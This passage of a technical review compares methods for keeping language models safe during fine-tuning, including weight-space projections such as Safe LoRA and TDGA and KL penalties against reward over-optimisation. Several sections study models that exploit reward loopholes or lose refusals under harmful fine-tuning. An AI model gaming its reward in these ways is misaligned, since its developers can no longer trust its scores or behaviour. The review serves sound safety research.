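The linear estimate ignores the curvature of the boundary. Suppose the acceptable region is a disc of radius 1 and the model is on its edge at (1, 0). A step of (0, 0.1) is tangent to the edge, so it satisfies the linearised limit, but it ends at a distance of 1.005 from the centre. After 100 such steps, each at right angles to the line from the centre to the current point, the distance is 1.41. The correction by Entesari and Fazlyab prevents this build-up because its formula contains the current value of $g$. Each step therefore also removes the excess left by the previous one, and the distance stays near 1.005.

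*Anytime-Feasible First-Order Optimization via Safe Sequential QCQP* (Wang and Fazlyab, 2025) removes even the small excess. The method adds a term to the condition that grows with the square of the step length, which tilts the step inwards. It then shortens the step until a direct check confirms that the new point is within the limit. The proof assumes exact values of the limit and its gradient. Wang and Fazlyab tested the method on a control problem with several agents.

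Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, prove that every intermediate policy stays safe. Their method, SCPO, starts from a simple controller that is known to be safe and adds a neural network whose output is initially zero. They assume that the linear estimate of each safety measure is wrong by at most $\frac{\ell}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$, where $\ell$ is a smoothness constant. Any step that satisfies

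$$g(\theta) + \nabla g(\theta)^{\top}\Delta + \frac{\ell}{2}\|\Delta\|^2 \le 0$$

is then safe. If the current policy is safe, a step of zero satisfies the condition, so a permitted step always exists. By induction, a run that starts safe remains safe.

The guarantee depends on $\ell$. In the two-weight example, the nearest permitted step is (0.3, 1) when $\ell$ is zero, about (0.22, 0.87) when it is 0.2, and about (0.12, 0.41) when it is 2. The proof fails if $\ell$ is too low, but setting it too high slows learning. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are difficult to compute for neural networks, so they estimate them from recent updates and then test each proposed policy on a set of safety-critical situations. If the policy fails, they raise $\ell$ and compute a smaller step. In practice, the assurance comes from these repeated tests and covers only the situations in the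 set.

SCPO respected the limits throughout both of its experiments, which were small. In one, a network learned a curve while keeping its output between −1.4 and 1.4 at 64 points. In the other, a network learned to control a system with two state variables by imitating a deliberately harmful expert. The paper describes SCPO as conservative, because the projection can only cut back a proposed update and does not look for a better direction.

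Testing every step of a language model's fine-tuning would take much more work. Entesari and Fazlyab's runs take 2,000 steps each, so testing each step once on their 700 prompts would require generating 1.4 million responses per run. Rejected steps would need further tests.

### Small batches and the optimiser

Entesari and Fazlyab instead estimate $g$ and its gradient from ten safety examples at each step. Suppose the limit is 5%. If the true share of failing examples is 15%, about 20% of random batches will contain no failures. If the true share is exactly 5%, about 40% of batches will contain at least one failure and so appear to break the limit. With a gain of $1/\eta$, each update is sized to correct the whole apparent excess in one step, which passes this noise on to the weights. A smaller gain would spread the correction over several batches but respond more slowly to real violations.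 Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a safety margin to $g$, which makes accidental violations less likely but does not restore the guarantee.

The proof also assumes that the weights move exactly along the corrected direction, but the paper lists AdamW as the optimiser for every method. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. If it receives (0.3, 1) as the direction at every step, it will move both weights by about the same amount, which restores the original direction of (1, 1). To keep the step inside the half-space, a method would have to project after the optimiser computes its update. *SPARD* takes the ordinary step first and corrects it afterwards, which would allow this.

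## Restricting updates to chosen directions in weight space

The half-space correction requires a new safety gradient at every step. Choosing a set of directions in weight space once and applying the same projection to every update takes less computation. The projection either keeps only the part of an update that lies along trusted directions or removes the part that lies along protected ones.

Restricting updates to chosen directions works only if a behaviour depends on a small set of directions that a developer can find in advance and that stay the same as the model changes. The restriction also doesn't limit how far the weights can move along the permitted directions.

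### Finding directions with singular value decomposition

Each layer of a language model multiplies an input vector by a weight matrix. Singular value decomposition, or SVD, splits a change in that matrix into a sum of simple changes:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term responds to one pattern in the input, $v_i$, and pushes the output in one direction, $u_i$, with a strength given by the singular value $\sigma_i$. The output directions are at right angles to one another, as are the input patterns, and the terms come in order of strength. If the matrix $U$ has the first $k$ output directions as its columns, the two projection matrices are

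$$P = UU^{\top}, \qquad P_\perp = I - UU^{\top}$$

For any later update $\Delta W$, $P\,\Delta W$ keeps only the part that changes the output along the chosen directions, and $P_\perp \Delta W$ removes that part. Multiplying $\Delta W$ on the right by a matrix built from the $v_i$ controls which inputs the update responds to.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and safety training changed its weights by $\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}$. This change has one term, with strength 5, output direction (0.6, 0.8) and input pattern (1, 0). If fine-tuning then pushes the output by (1, 0), $P$ keeps (0.36, 0.48) of the push and $P_\perp$ keeps (0.64, −0.48).

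### Safe LoRA

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the difference in weights between a chat model and its base model represents safety. For each layer, it computes $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$. Publishers of open-weight models often release both versions, so the method needs no safety examples or extra training.

The developer trains a LoRA adapter as usual. Safe LoRA then projects each layer's update and measures the cosine similarity between the projected and original versions. If the similarity is below a threshold $\tau$, the projected update replaces the original. The other layers keep their original updates, because projecting every layer would remove more of what the model learned about the task.

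The standard formula for projecting onto the column space of $V$ is $V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$. If $V$ is square and has full rank, this is the identity matrix, so the projection changes nothing. If $V$ is square but lacks full rank, the inverse does not exist. Hsu and colleagues report that the formula reduced harm substantially for square matrices, which suggests that their computed inverse was not exact.

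By default, Safe LoRA replaces the projection with a faster substitute, $VV^{\top}/\|V\|_F$, where $\|V\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. The substitute multiplies the part of an update along $u_i$ by $\sigma_i^2/\|V\|_F$, whereas a true projection multiplies it by 1 or 0. In the two-output example the factor is 5, and it would be 0.05 if safety training had changed the weights a hundredth as much. When every singular value is below 1, the substitute shrinks the update in every direction, so some of Safe LoRA's effect may come from undoing the fine-tuning.

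The original results for Llama 2 7B Chat were strong. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts the model did not refuse, judged by keywords, followed by a quality score. GPT-4 rated quality out of 10, except for summaries, where the score measures overlap with reference summaries.

| Fine-tuning data | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 3.0%, 6.3 | 95.8%, 4.5 | 3.0%, 6.3 |
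| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 3.0%, 34% | 45.5%, 50.7% | 8.8%, 49.8% |
| Alpaca, about 50,000 ordinary instructions | 3.0%, 6.3 | 86.7%, 5.1 | 6.7%, 5.6 |

For the purely harmful data, Hsu and colleagues projected every layer and got a model almost identical to the original in both scores, which they could also have achieved by discarding the adapter. The summarisation result is better evidence, because the model kept nearly all of its new skill when they projected about 11% of the layers. For Llama 3 8B, they had to project about 35% of the layers, which halved the rate from 20.6% to 10.3%. Just adding ten safety examples to the training data lowered it to 8.5%, with nearly the same summary quality.

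### SaLoRA and later comparisons

*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) keeps updates out of the directions associated with safety, rather than inside them. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise harmful prompts with safe answers from a model's internal activations. After LoRA fine-tuning, the classifiers' accuracy fell by more than 10% in each layer. From this, the researchers concluded that fine-tuning had changed the features that trigger refusals.

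SaLoRA runs about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the original model and finds the 32 leading directions of each layer's output, which form the columns of $U$. It then places the fixed matrix $I - UU^{\top}$ after the adapter. Because this matrix is part of the network, the adapter cannot push the output in those directions. The restriction makes training harder, so SaLoRA also initialises the adapter with directions that matter for the task. Without this initialisation, it did worse than ordinary LoRA on commonsense questions.

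An adapter under SaLoRA can still change a layer's response to harmful prompts in the unprotected directions. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a projection on the input side, which limits the update to patterns absent from a sample of harmful prompts, so the layer's output on those prompts stays the same. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) uses a similar projection.

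CSULoRA shrinks the suspect parts of a finished adapter instead of removing them. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, take the leading input and output directions of the difference between the chat and base models. They keep the part of the update that lies within both sets. The other three parts lie within only one set or neither, and each is multiplied by

$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1 + E_b/E_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad E_{\text{ref}} = E_{\text{both}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}}$$

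where $E$ is the sum of the squared entries. If 15% of the total is within both sets, a part with 75% shrinks to about a fifth of its size, while a part with 5% keeps four fifths.

The next table gives the percentage rates of harmful responses or non-refusals. Li and colleagues ran the three Alpaca tests with rank-16 adapters. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues ran the other two on 19,000 instruction-following examples mixed with 1,000 unsafe ones.

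| Model and data | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA | CSULoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 0.0 | 23.7 | 15.7 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 1.4 | 11.7 | 8.5 | 2.9 | – |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca | 47.8 | 82.5 | 63.0 | 31.7 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 5% unsafe | 2.7 | 60.6 | 62.1 | 40.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 5% unsafe | 2.5 | 48.9 | 4.0 | 54.6 | 1.4 |

Safe LoRA nearly restored Gemma's refusals but did not improve Llama 3.2's. SaLoRA did well in its developers' tests but poorly on both models in the later tests. Safe LoRA's threshold also needs tuning for each model. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used 0.5 after finding that, at 0.35, the method projected so few parts of the model that it made almost no difference. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports searching values from 0.1 to 1.0.

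CSULoRA did best on both models in its developers' own tests. On Llama it kept about 60% of the gain in instruction following, and on Gemma it scored slightly higher than ordinary LoRA. The developers counted refusals by matching phrases, so the test did not measure how harmful the other responses were.

These comparisons do not include an adapter simply scaled down by the same amount. If a model regains its refusals before it loses its new skill as its adapter is scaled down, scaling alone might explain part of the benefit. This explanation fits Entesari and Fazlyab's tests, in which Safe LoRA kept harm close to its starting level but the models learned almost no mathematics.

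### Trusted directions from a clean training run

A developer can also take directions from the task itself. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this to stop a model from exploiting a loophole in its reward.

They first compared a clean training run with one in which the model learned to exploit the loophole. For each weight matrix, they compared the total change by step 20 with the total change by step 80, measuring how similar their leading output directions were, where 1 means identical. The clean run averaged about 0.8 for nearly every type of matrix. The other run averaged about 0.2 less, and its lowest-scoring layers fell below 0.1. This does not show that the change of direction caused the exploitation, since learning any new strategy could change the update's direction.

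Their method, trusted-direction gradient alignment or TDGA, has three stages:

1. Train the model for a small number of supervised steps on clean data.
2. Apply SVD to the change in each weight matrix, and keep the $K$ leading output directions $U$ and their singular values.
3. During reinforcement learning, replace each gradient $G$ with

$$G_{\parallel} = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_K)\,U^{\top}G, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

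With one direction, the weight $\alpha_1$ is 1 and the operation is an ordinary projection. With more than one, the operation also shrinks the gradient. For example, five equally strong directions would each have a weight of 0.2, which slows learning unless the optimiser rescales the gradient.

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 mathematics problems with a loophole planted in the prompts. They measured true reward on problems without the loophole. The baselines were gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which both steer training toward weights where small changes have little effect.

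| Method | Highest true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| TDGA, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| TDGA, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| TDGA, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The highest scores were similar, so TDGA's main benefit was preserving the model's ability to solve the problems. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps, as the model learned to rely on the loophole. With one trusted direction, the proxy reward did not reach that level in 400 steps.

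With five or ten directions, however, the model avoided the loophole only until about step 200, so these settings delayed the problem without preventing it. If the stated batch size counts responses, an epoch is about 95 steps, and the two-epoch scores come from just before the model began using the loophole.

The experiment also does not show that restricting direction works better than restricting distance. Every run used a KL coefficient of 0.001, a penalty so weak that, at the optimum, one point of reward multiplies a response's odds by $e^{1000}$. Deng and colleagues, who call the study preliminary, did not test a stronger penalty. They also did not run a baseline that confined the gradient to random directions, so it is unclear whether the clean directions matter or whether any equally tight restriction would delay the exploitation. The method also requires training data known to be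 free of the loophole, which is harder to ensure before anyone has discovered it.

### Protecting general ability during safety training

Safety training often makes a model worse at other tasks. To reduce this loss, a developer can also use these methods to limit changes along the directions in weight space that matter for general ability.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, do this with a method called OGPSA. It computes one gradient on a small set of examples for each ability it should protect, such as helpfulness and truthfulness. After making these gradients perpendicular to one another, it removes their directions from every safety gradient:

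$$\tilde g_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - U U^{\top} g_{\text{safe}}$$

A small step in the remaining direction leaves the losses on the reference examples unchanged, to a first approximation. Of all directions with that property, this one reduces the safety loss fastest.

They trained two models on 10,000 safety examples, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. Their summary measure, the average gain over the starting model, rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. It averages percentage changes across ten benchmarks, which gives great weight to benchmarks with low starting scores. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions on which Qwen starts at 3.3%, accounts for about 86% of the improvement for Qwen and more than all of it for Llama. The individual scores are more informative. Each cell gives the score before training, after ordinary training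 and after OGPSA, and higher is better throughout:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 64.3, 51.9, 64.0 | 67.3, 43.3, 57.7 |
| Robustness to altered text (AdvGLUE) | 77.6, 66.9, 72.4 | 46.3, 34.5, 43.7 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3, 0.5, 3.0 | 1.9, 0.3, 3.3 |
| Safety (StrongReject) | 44.8, 95.5, 97.1 | 56.6, 99.9, 94.5 |
| Safety (WildChat) | 16.0, 65.8, 63.6 | 15.8, 59.4, 45.8 |

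OGPSA prevented most of the loss in instruction following, at little cost to Qwen's safety but a larger cost to Llama's.

A gradient describes the loss only near the current weights, so OGPSA recalculates its protected directions as the model changes during training. In an ablation using DPO on Qwen, updating the directions every five steps gave 3.4% on SimpleQA and 72.6% on StrongReject. Fixing them at the start gave 1.5% and 65.1%, close to the 1.6% and 63.6% of ordinary DPO.

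Null-space constrained policy optimisation, or NSPO, gets good results from directions that it calculates only once. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, record the inputs $K$ that each layer receives on 1,000 examples of commonsense, mathematics and programming tasks. SVD of $KK^{\top}$ shows which input patterns those tasks use. Collecting the unused patterns in a matrix $\hat U$, they replace each gradient with

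$$G\,\hat U\hat U^{\top}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad (G\,\hat U\hat U^{\top})\,K = 0$$

The update then does not change the layer's output for those examples. If this holds for every updated layer, the next layer's inputs do not change either, so the projection stays valid however far the weights move.

The examples contain so many tokens that few patterns are completely unused. Niu and colleagues therefore treat a pattern as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how strongly it appears in the data, is at most 0.0005. A higher cut-off makes the model safer but less capable. Using more examples has the opposite effect, because it leaves fewer unused patterns available for safety training.

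NSPO drops GRPO's KL penalty, which would pull the model back toward a less safe reference policy. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, NSPO reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful responses from 13.8% to 0.5% and Llama 3 8B's from 7.5% to 0.2%. Qwen's scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge stayed the same or rose slightly, but Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. A competing method, W-DOOR, made Qwen about as safe on HarmBench but lowered its score on competition mathematics problems from 74.8% to 37.2%.

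In an ablation, GRPO without a KL penalty made the models safe but less capable. Adding a penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ protected their capabilities but made them less safe, while NSPO did well on both safety and capability. This ablation compares restricting direction with restricting distance more directly than the TDGA comparison does, though it covers only one penalty strength.

OGPSA and NSPO both project the gradient before the optimiser uses it, so an optimiser such as AdamW can partly undo the projection, as it can with the half-space correction.

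### Whether safety has directions of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the assumption behind Safe LoRA and similar defences. They used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each, they applied SVD to the weight difference between the base and chat models, and to the weight change from training the base model on safe responses alone. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics, harmful responses, or a mixture with 20% harmful data.

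They projected each finished update onto the leading safety directions, or removed those directions from it. As controls, they used directions chosen at random from the same SVD and directions from a random matrix. If the leading directions were specific to safety, projection should affect harmful behaviour much more than performance on mathematics.

The table shows results for the mixed data with half of the directions kept. Each cell gives accuracy on school mathematics, followed by a harmfulness score from 1 (safest) to 5.

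| Model | Before | Full update | Leading safety directions | Directions from a random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47%, 1.55 | 60%, 2.16 | 55%, 1.80 | 52%, 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61%, 1.47 | 73%, 1.99 | 65%, 1.69 | 64%, 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74%, 1.30 | 81%, 1.96 | 75%, 1.60 | 75%, 1.48 |

Keeping the leading safety directions preserved more of the harmful behaviour than keeping random ones, and for the two smaller models it also preserved more of the mathematical ability. Removing the leading directions reduced accuracy faster than removing random ones, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly affect behaviour in general. They found no individual layer that separated safety from usefulness.

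They then looked for a safety subspace by measuring how much the main directions of different updates overlap. Alignment training and harmful fine-tuning change safety in opposite ways, so their updates should share safety directions if such directions exist. But in the chat models, the largest overlap was between the mathematics update and the harmful one. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with activations from harmless prompts.

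These results are strong evidence against the idea that the main directions of an alignment update are specific to safety. They also make it more likely that Safe LoRA works by weakening the update. They do not explain why safety sometimes improved far more than usefulness declined, as in the original summarisation test and both CSULoRA tests. Perhaps modestly weakening the update is enough to restore refusals without removing a skill such as summarising.

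The experiments test only some ways of finding directions, so they cannot establish the broader conclusion that safety is not linearly separable. TDGA, for example, needs only some difference between the directions for solving the task and those for exploiting the loophole, not a safety subspace. The overlap between useful and harmful updates suggests that this difference may be small, which fits the finding that models with five or ten trusted directions eventually learned to exploit the loophole.

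Limits measured at each step do not need a separate safety subspace either. The half-space correction uses the gradient of the safety measure at the current weights, whether or not that direction also matters for the task. If it does, the correction reduces task accuracy, which may explain why Entesari and Fazlyab's smaller Qwen model improved so much less at mathematics under the constraint.

### Other ways of finding safety directions

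Some researchers argue that safety directions exist but SVD of the weights is a poor way to find them. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) instead uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features. It proves that these features can reveal the safety directions with arbitrarily small error, while a direct search in the original activations always leaves some error. The proof assumes that activations are sparse combinations of separate concepts and that some of those concepts concern safety. Ponkshe and colleagues would dispute the second assumption.

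*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA changes weights in directions almost perpendicular to the main directions of the model's original weights. The similarity was usually below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 when training updated all the weights. This may explain why LoRA safety training does little damage to other abilities. The result does not show that later fine-tuning will avoid the safety directions, because the paper compares the safety updates with the original weights, not with later updates.

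In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) accept that safety is spread across many weights, and change the coordinates of the weight matrix before choosing what to freeze. Their method, WSR-Tune, applies SVD to the inputs a layer receives when the model processes harmful prompts paired with refusals. The columns of the resulting matrix $U$ are patterns in those inputs, and the method rewrites the weight matrix as $\tilde W = WU$, so that each entry of $\tilde W$ controls how one output responds to one pattern. It freezes the 10% of entries to which the safety loss is most sensitive and trains the rest.

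Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 7B model and averaged the success rates of four types of harmful request. The average was 53.8% with nothing frozen, 34.0% after freezing 10% of the original weights and 18.4% after freezing half of them. WSR-Tune reached 14.7% with 10% frozen. They also report that WSR-Tune balances safety and task performance better than methods that use the original coordinates. These findings are compatible with the negative results on safety subspaces, because WSR-Tune needs coordinates in which some entries matter much more to safety than to the new task, rather than directions that affect safety alone.

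## Whether staying close to the starting model keeps behaviour acceptable

Suppose a model gives one kind of bad response once in every 1,000 replies. If training makes it give that kind of response every time, each such response becomes 1,000 times as likely, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Over a 500-token response, this is only 0.014 nats per token. The total would have been within the 10-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues used for cheerful fiction.

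A partial change costs much less:

| Share of bad responses after training | Smallest possible KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 nats |
| 10% | 0.37 nats |
| 50% | 2.8 nats |
| 100% | 6.9 nats |

To guarantee a rate of bad behaviour below 1% on its own, a KL limit would therefore have to be about 0.014 nats for the whole response. A model that learns to give only the better half of its usual answers already has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the starting model. Any KL limit that allows useful training therefore also allows a large rise in rare bad behaviour. Whether the rise happens depends on which behaviour the reward and the training data reinforce.

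### Errors in the proxy reward

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a model trains on a faulty reward. They treated one reward function as the truth and trained on a simpler proxy that agreed closely with it on the starting model's responses. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that the true reward rose and then fell as the model moved away from the starting model, roughly following an upside-down parabola. Researchers call the fall over-optimisation. Ackermann and colleagues cite the 2022 study as evidence that a KL penalty may not improve the final result.

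Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when a KL penalty can prevent this. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the reward model's error. Whether the penalty can work depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$, as $t^{-3}$ does. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

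With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn a very high reward while staying almost identical to the reference. Choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the share of responses with errors above $t$ to $c/t$. These responses add about $c$ or more to the average reward, however high the threshold is. The KL cost is approximately

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr(X > t)}$$

The table gives the cost of raising the average reward by at least 10 points:

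| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above it | Chance of $t^{-3}$ (heavy) | Chance of $e^{-t}$ (light) | Normal distribution (light) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats | 500 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats | 5,000 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats | 5 million nats |

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy with the highest threshold behaves exactly like the reference in 99.999% of replies, so its true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also show that filtering for responses with very high rewards, instead of penalising KL divergence, fails in the same way under slightly stronger assumptions.

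The penalty does work if the error $X$ is light-tailed and independent of the true value $V$. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$. When $V$ and $X$ are independent, the factor $e^{X/\beta}$ doesn't affect the distribution of $V$, so weakening the penalty raises the true value just as it would with a perfect reward model.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice using two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from a Llama 2 chat model with the larger one. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except for the larger model's rewards for random tokens, where the result was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting. A policy that produced the best string it found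 in 1% of replies would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the starting model. A policy with the same divergence could instead always give the best of about 600,000 ordinary responses.

These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but the assumption that they are independent of $V$ is much less realistic. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which $V$ is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 on responses within one unit of the average. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet more than 99% of the responses that score above 4 are mediocre ones with large positive errors, and the share rises with the threshold. Such dependence could explain why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation even though the reward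 models tested later appear light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself account for the success of training on human feedback so far.

Catastrophic Goodhart cannot occur with a bounded reward. If a program gives 1 for a passing answer and 0 for a failing one, a policy within 0.02 nats of the reference can raise its average reward by at most 0.1. Clipping an unbounded reward gives the same protection but distorts some tasks. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses. A bounded reward can still favour a bad response that the reference gives once in 1,000 replies.

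Combining several reward models can reduce errors in the reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the individual models' errors are unbiased, the result of training on an ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward as the ensemble grows. Adding more models does not remove an error that they all share.

### When the reference policy only imitates acceptable conduct

The reference policy, like the reward, can be a weakness because it is an approximation. A pretrained language model predicts what people would write and may give some probability to things they would never write.

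Staying close to the starting model doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never respond in a certain way, but the model does so once in 1,000 replies. Training the model to predict people's text barely penalises this mistake, because the KL divergence, with the people's distribution first, is only 0.001 nats. A policy that always responds this way has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the model but an infinite divergence from the people.

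Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal predictor has this weakness. Their proof uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts how trusted people behave, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts whatever earns the most reward. No data collected before the event can distinguish the two. If the second program is $L$ bits longer, it keeps at least $2^{-L}$ times the weight of the first. A policy that switches to maximising reward after the event therefore has a total KL divergence from the predictor of at most about $0.69L$ nats, however long it continues.

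More data helps little. As the simplest unprecedented events occur, those that remain take longer to describe, but this extra length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The argument concerns a predictor that nobody can build, and it matters for safety only if near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour and the agent is capable enough to find that behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for the same effect in a real model. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. The Mixtral base model served as both the reference policy and the student, and a separate classifier rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. With an ordinary fixed penalty, the agent found a high-reward strategy that outweighed the penalty. When they raised the coefficient, the agent learned nothing. They replaced the penalty with a network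 design that strictly limits the total KL divergence over a 256-token conversation.

With a limit of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 per exchange. The first few silences used much of the 20 nats. Once the transcript contained several empty replies, the base model predicted more of them, so further silences used almost none. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of them on the same strategy but succeeded less often. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's conversations better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

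A KL limit of 10 nats lets the fine-tuned model always do something the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores the student in even one in 22,000 of the human conversations in the training data. When they lengthened the conversation but kept the same limits on total divergence, the divergence per token fell, yet empty replies were about as frequent under the 10-nat limit and more frequent under the 20-nat limit. This is good evidence that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token, but it comes from a handful of runs with one base model. The runs did not test the theoretical claim that the policies with the highest rewards tend to be simple.

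Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and the probability left over is its chance of asking a person for help. With high probability, this policy never makes an action more likely than the trusted people would, so limiting a model's KL divergence from the policy also limits its divergence from those people's behaviour. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a policy for a large model.

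### Other measures of closeness

Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation would be worse than limiting KL divergence, even if the reference were perfectly trustworthy. The best policy within a total variation limit raises the probability only of actions with the highest reward. A limit of 0.05 would let a policy take an action 5% of the time that the reference never takes, whereas any finite KL limit would forbid that action.

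Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a measure that is stricter than KL divergence about rare responses. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation $r$ on the reference policy's behaviour. They define reward hacking as training on the proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the reference. If $G$ is a policy's gain over the reference, in standard deviations, they prove that

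$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right]$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ averages the probability ratio itself, whereas KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, proxy rewards follow a normal distribution, and the new policy gives only the best-scoring share of the reference's responses:

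| Responses kept | KL | $\chi^2$ | Proxy gain | Guaranteed change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 0.69 | 1 | 0.80 | +0.25 |
| Best tenth | 2.3 | 9 | 1.75 | −0.06 |
| Best 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 999 | 3.37 | −19.5 |

The guarantee, which covers the worst case, ends at slightly over 2 nats. If the true and proxy rewards were jointly normal, keeping the response with the highest proxy reward out of 1,000 would raise the true reward by 2.7 standard deviations. But a correlation measured on ordinary responses is weak evidence about such a rare response, and the bound has to allow for the correlation not holding there.

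Laidlaw and colleagues also propose a penalty that compares the two policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches each situation and what it does there. The usual penalty compares the policies' choices in each situation. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but they can differ greatly for an agent that takes many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy in its choices, while patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

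They tested each approach with five random seeds per setting. In the chat task, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward at the best penalty strength, where higher is better:

| Restraint | Chat | Glucose (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.16 | −599.0 | −57.38 |
| Reference policy, untrained | 16.37 | −72.6 | −2.28 |
| KL between choices | 16.81 | −73.4 | −1.33 |
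| $\chi^2$ between choices | 16.94 | −74.8 | −1.29 |
| KL between occupancy measures | – | −48.9 | −1.25 |
| $\chi^2$ between occupancy measures | – | −47.6 | −1.15 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented the collapse in all three tasks, which supports using it. In the chat task, the advantage of chi-squared divergence was smaller than the variation between the KL runs. Comparing occupancy measures mattered much more in the glucose task, where none of the penalties on individual choices improved on the reference. This suggests that the usual penalty may work less well for agents than for chatbots.

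### Forgetting

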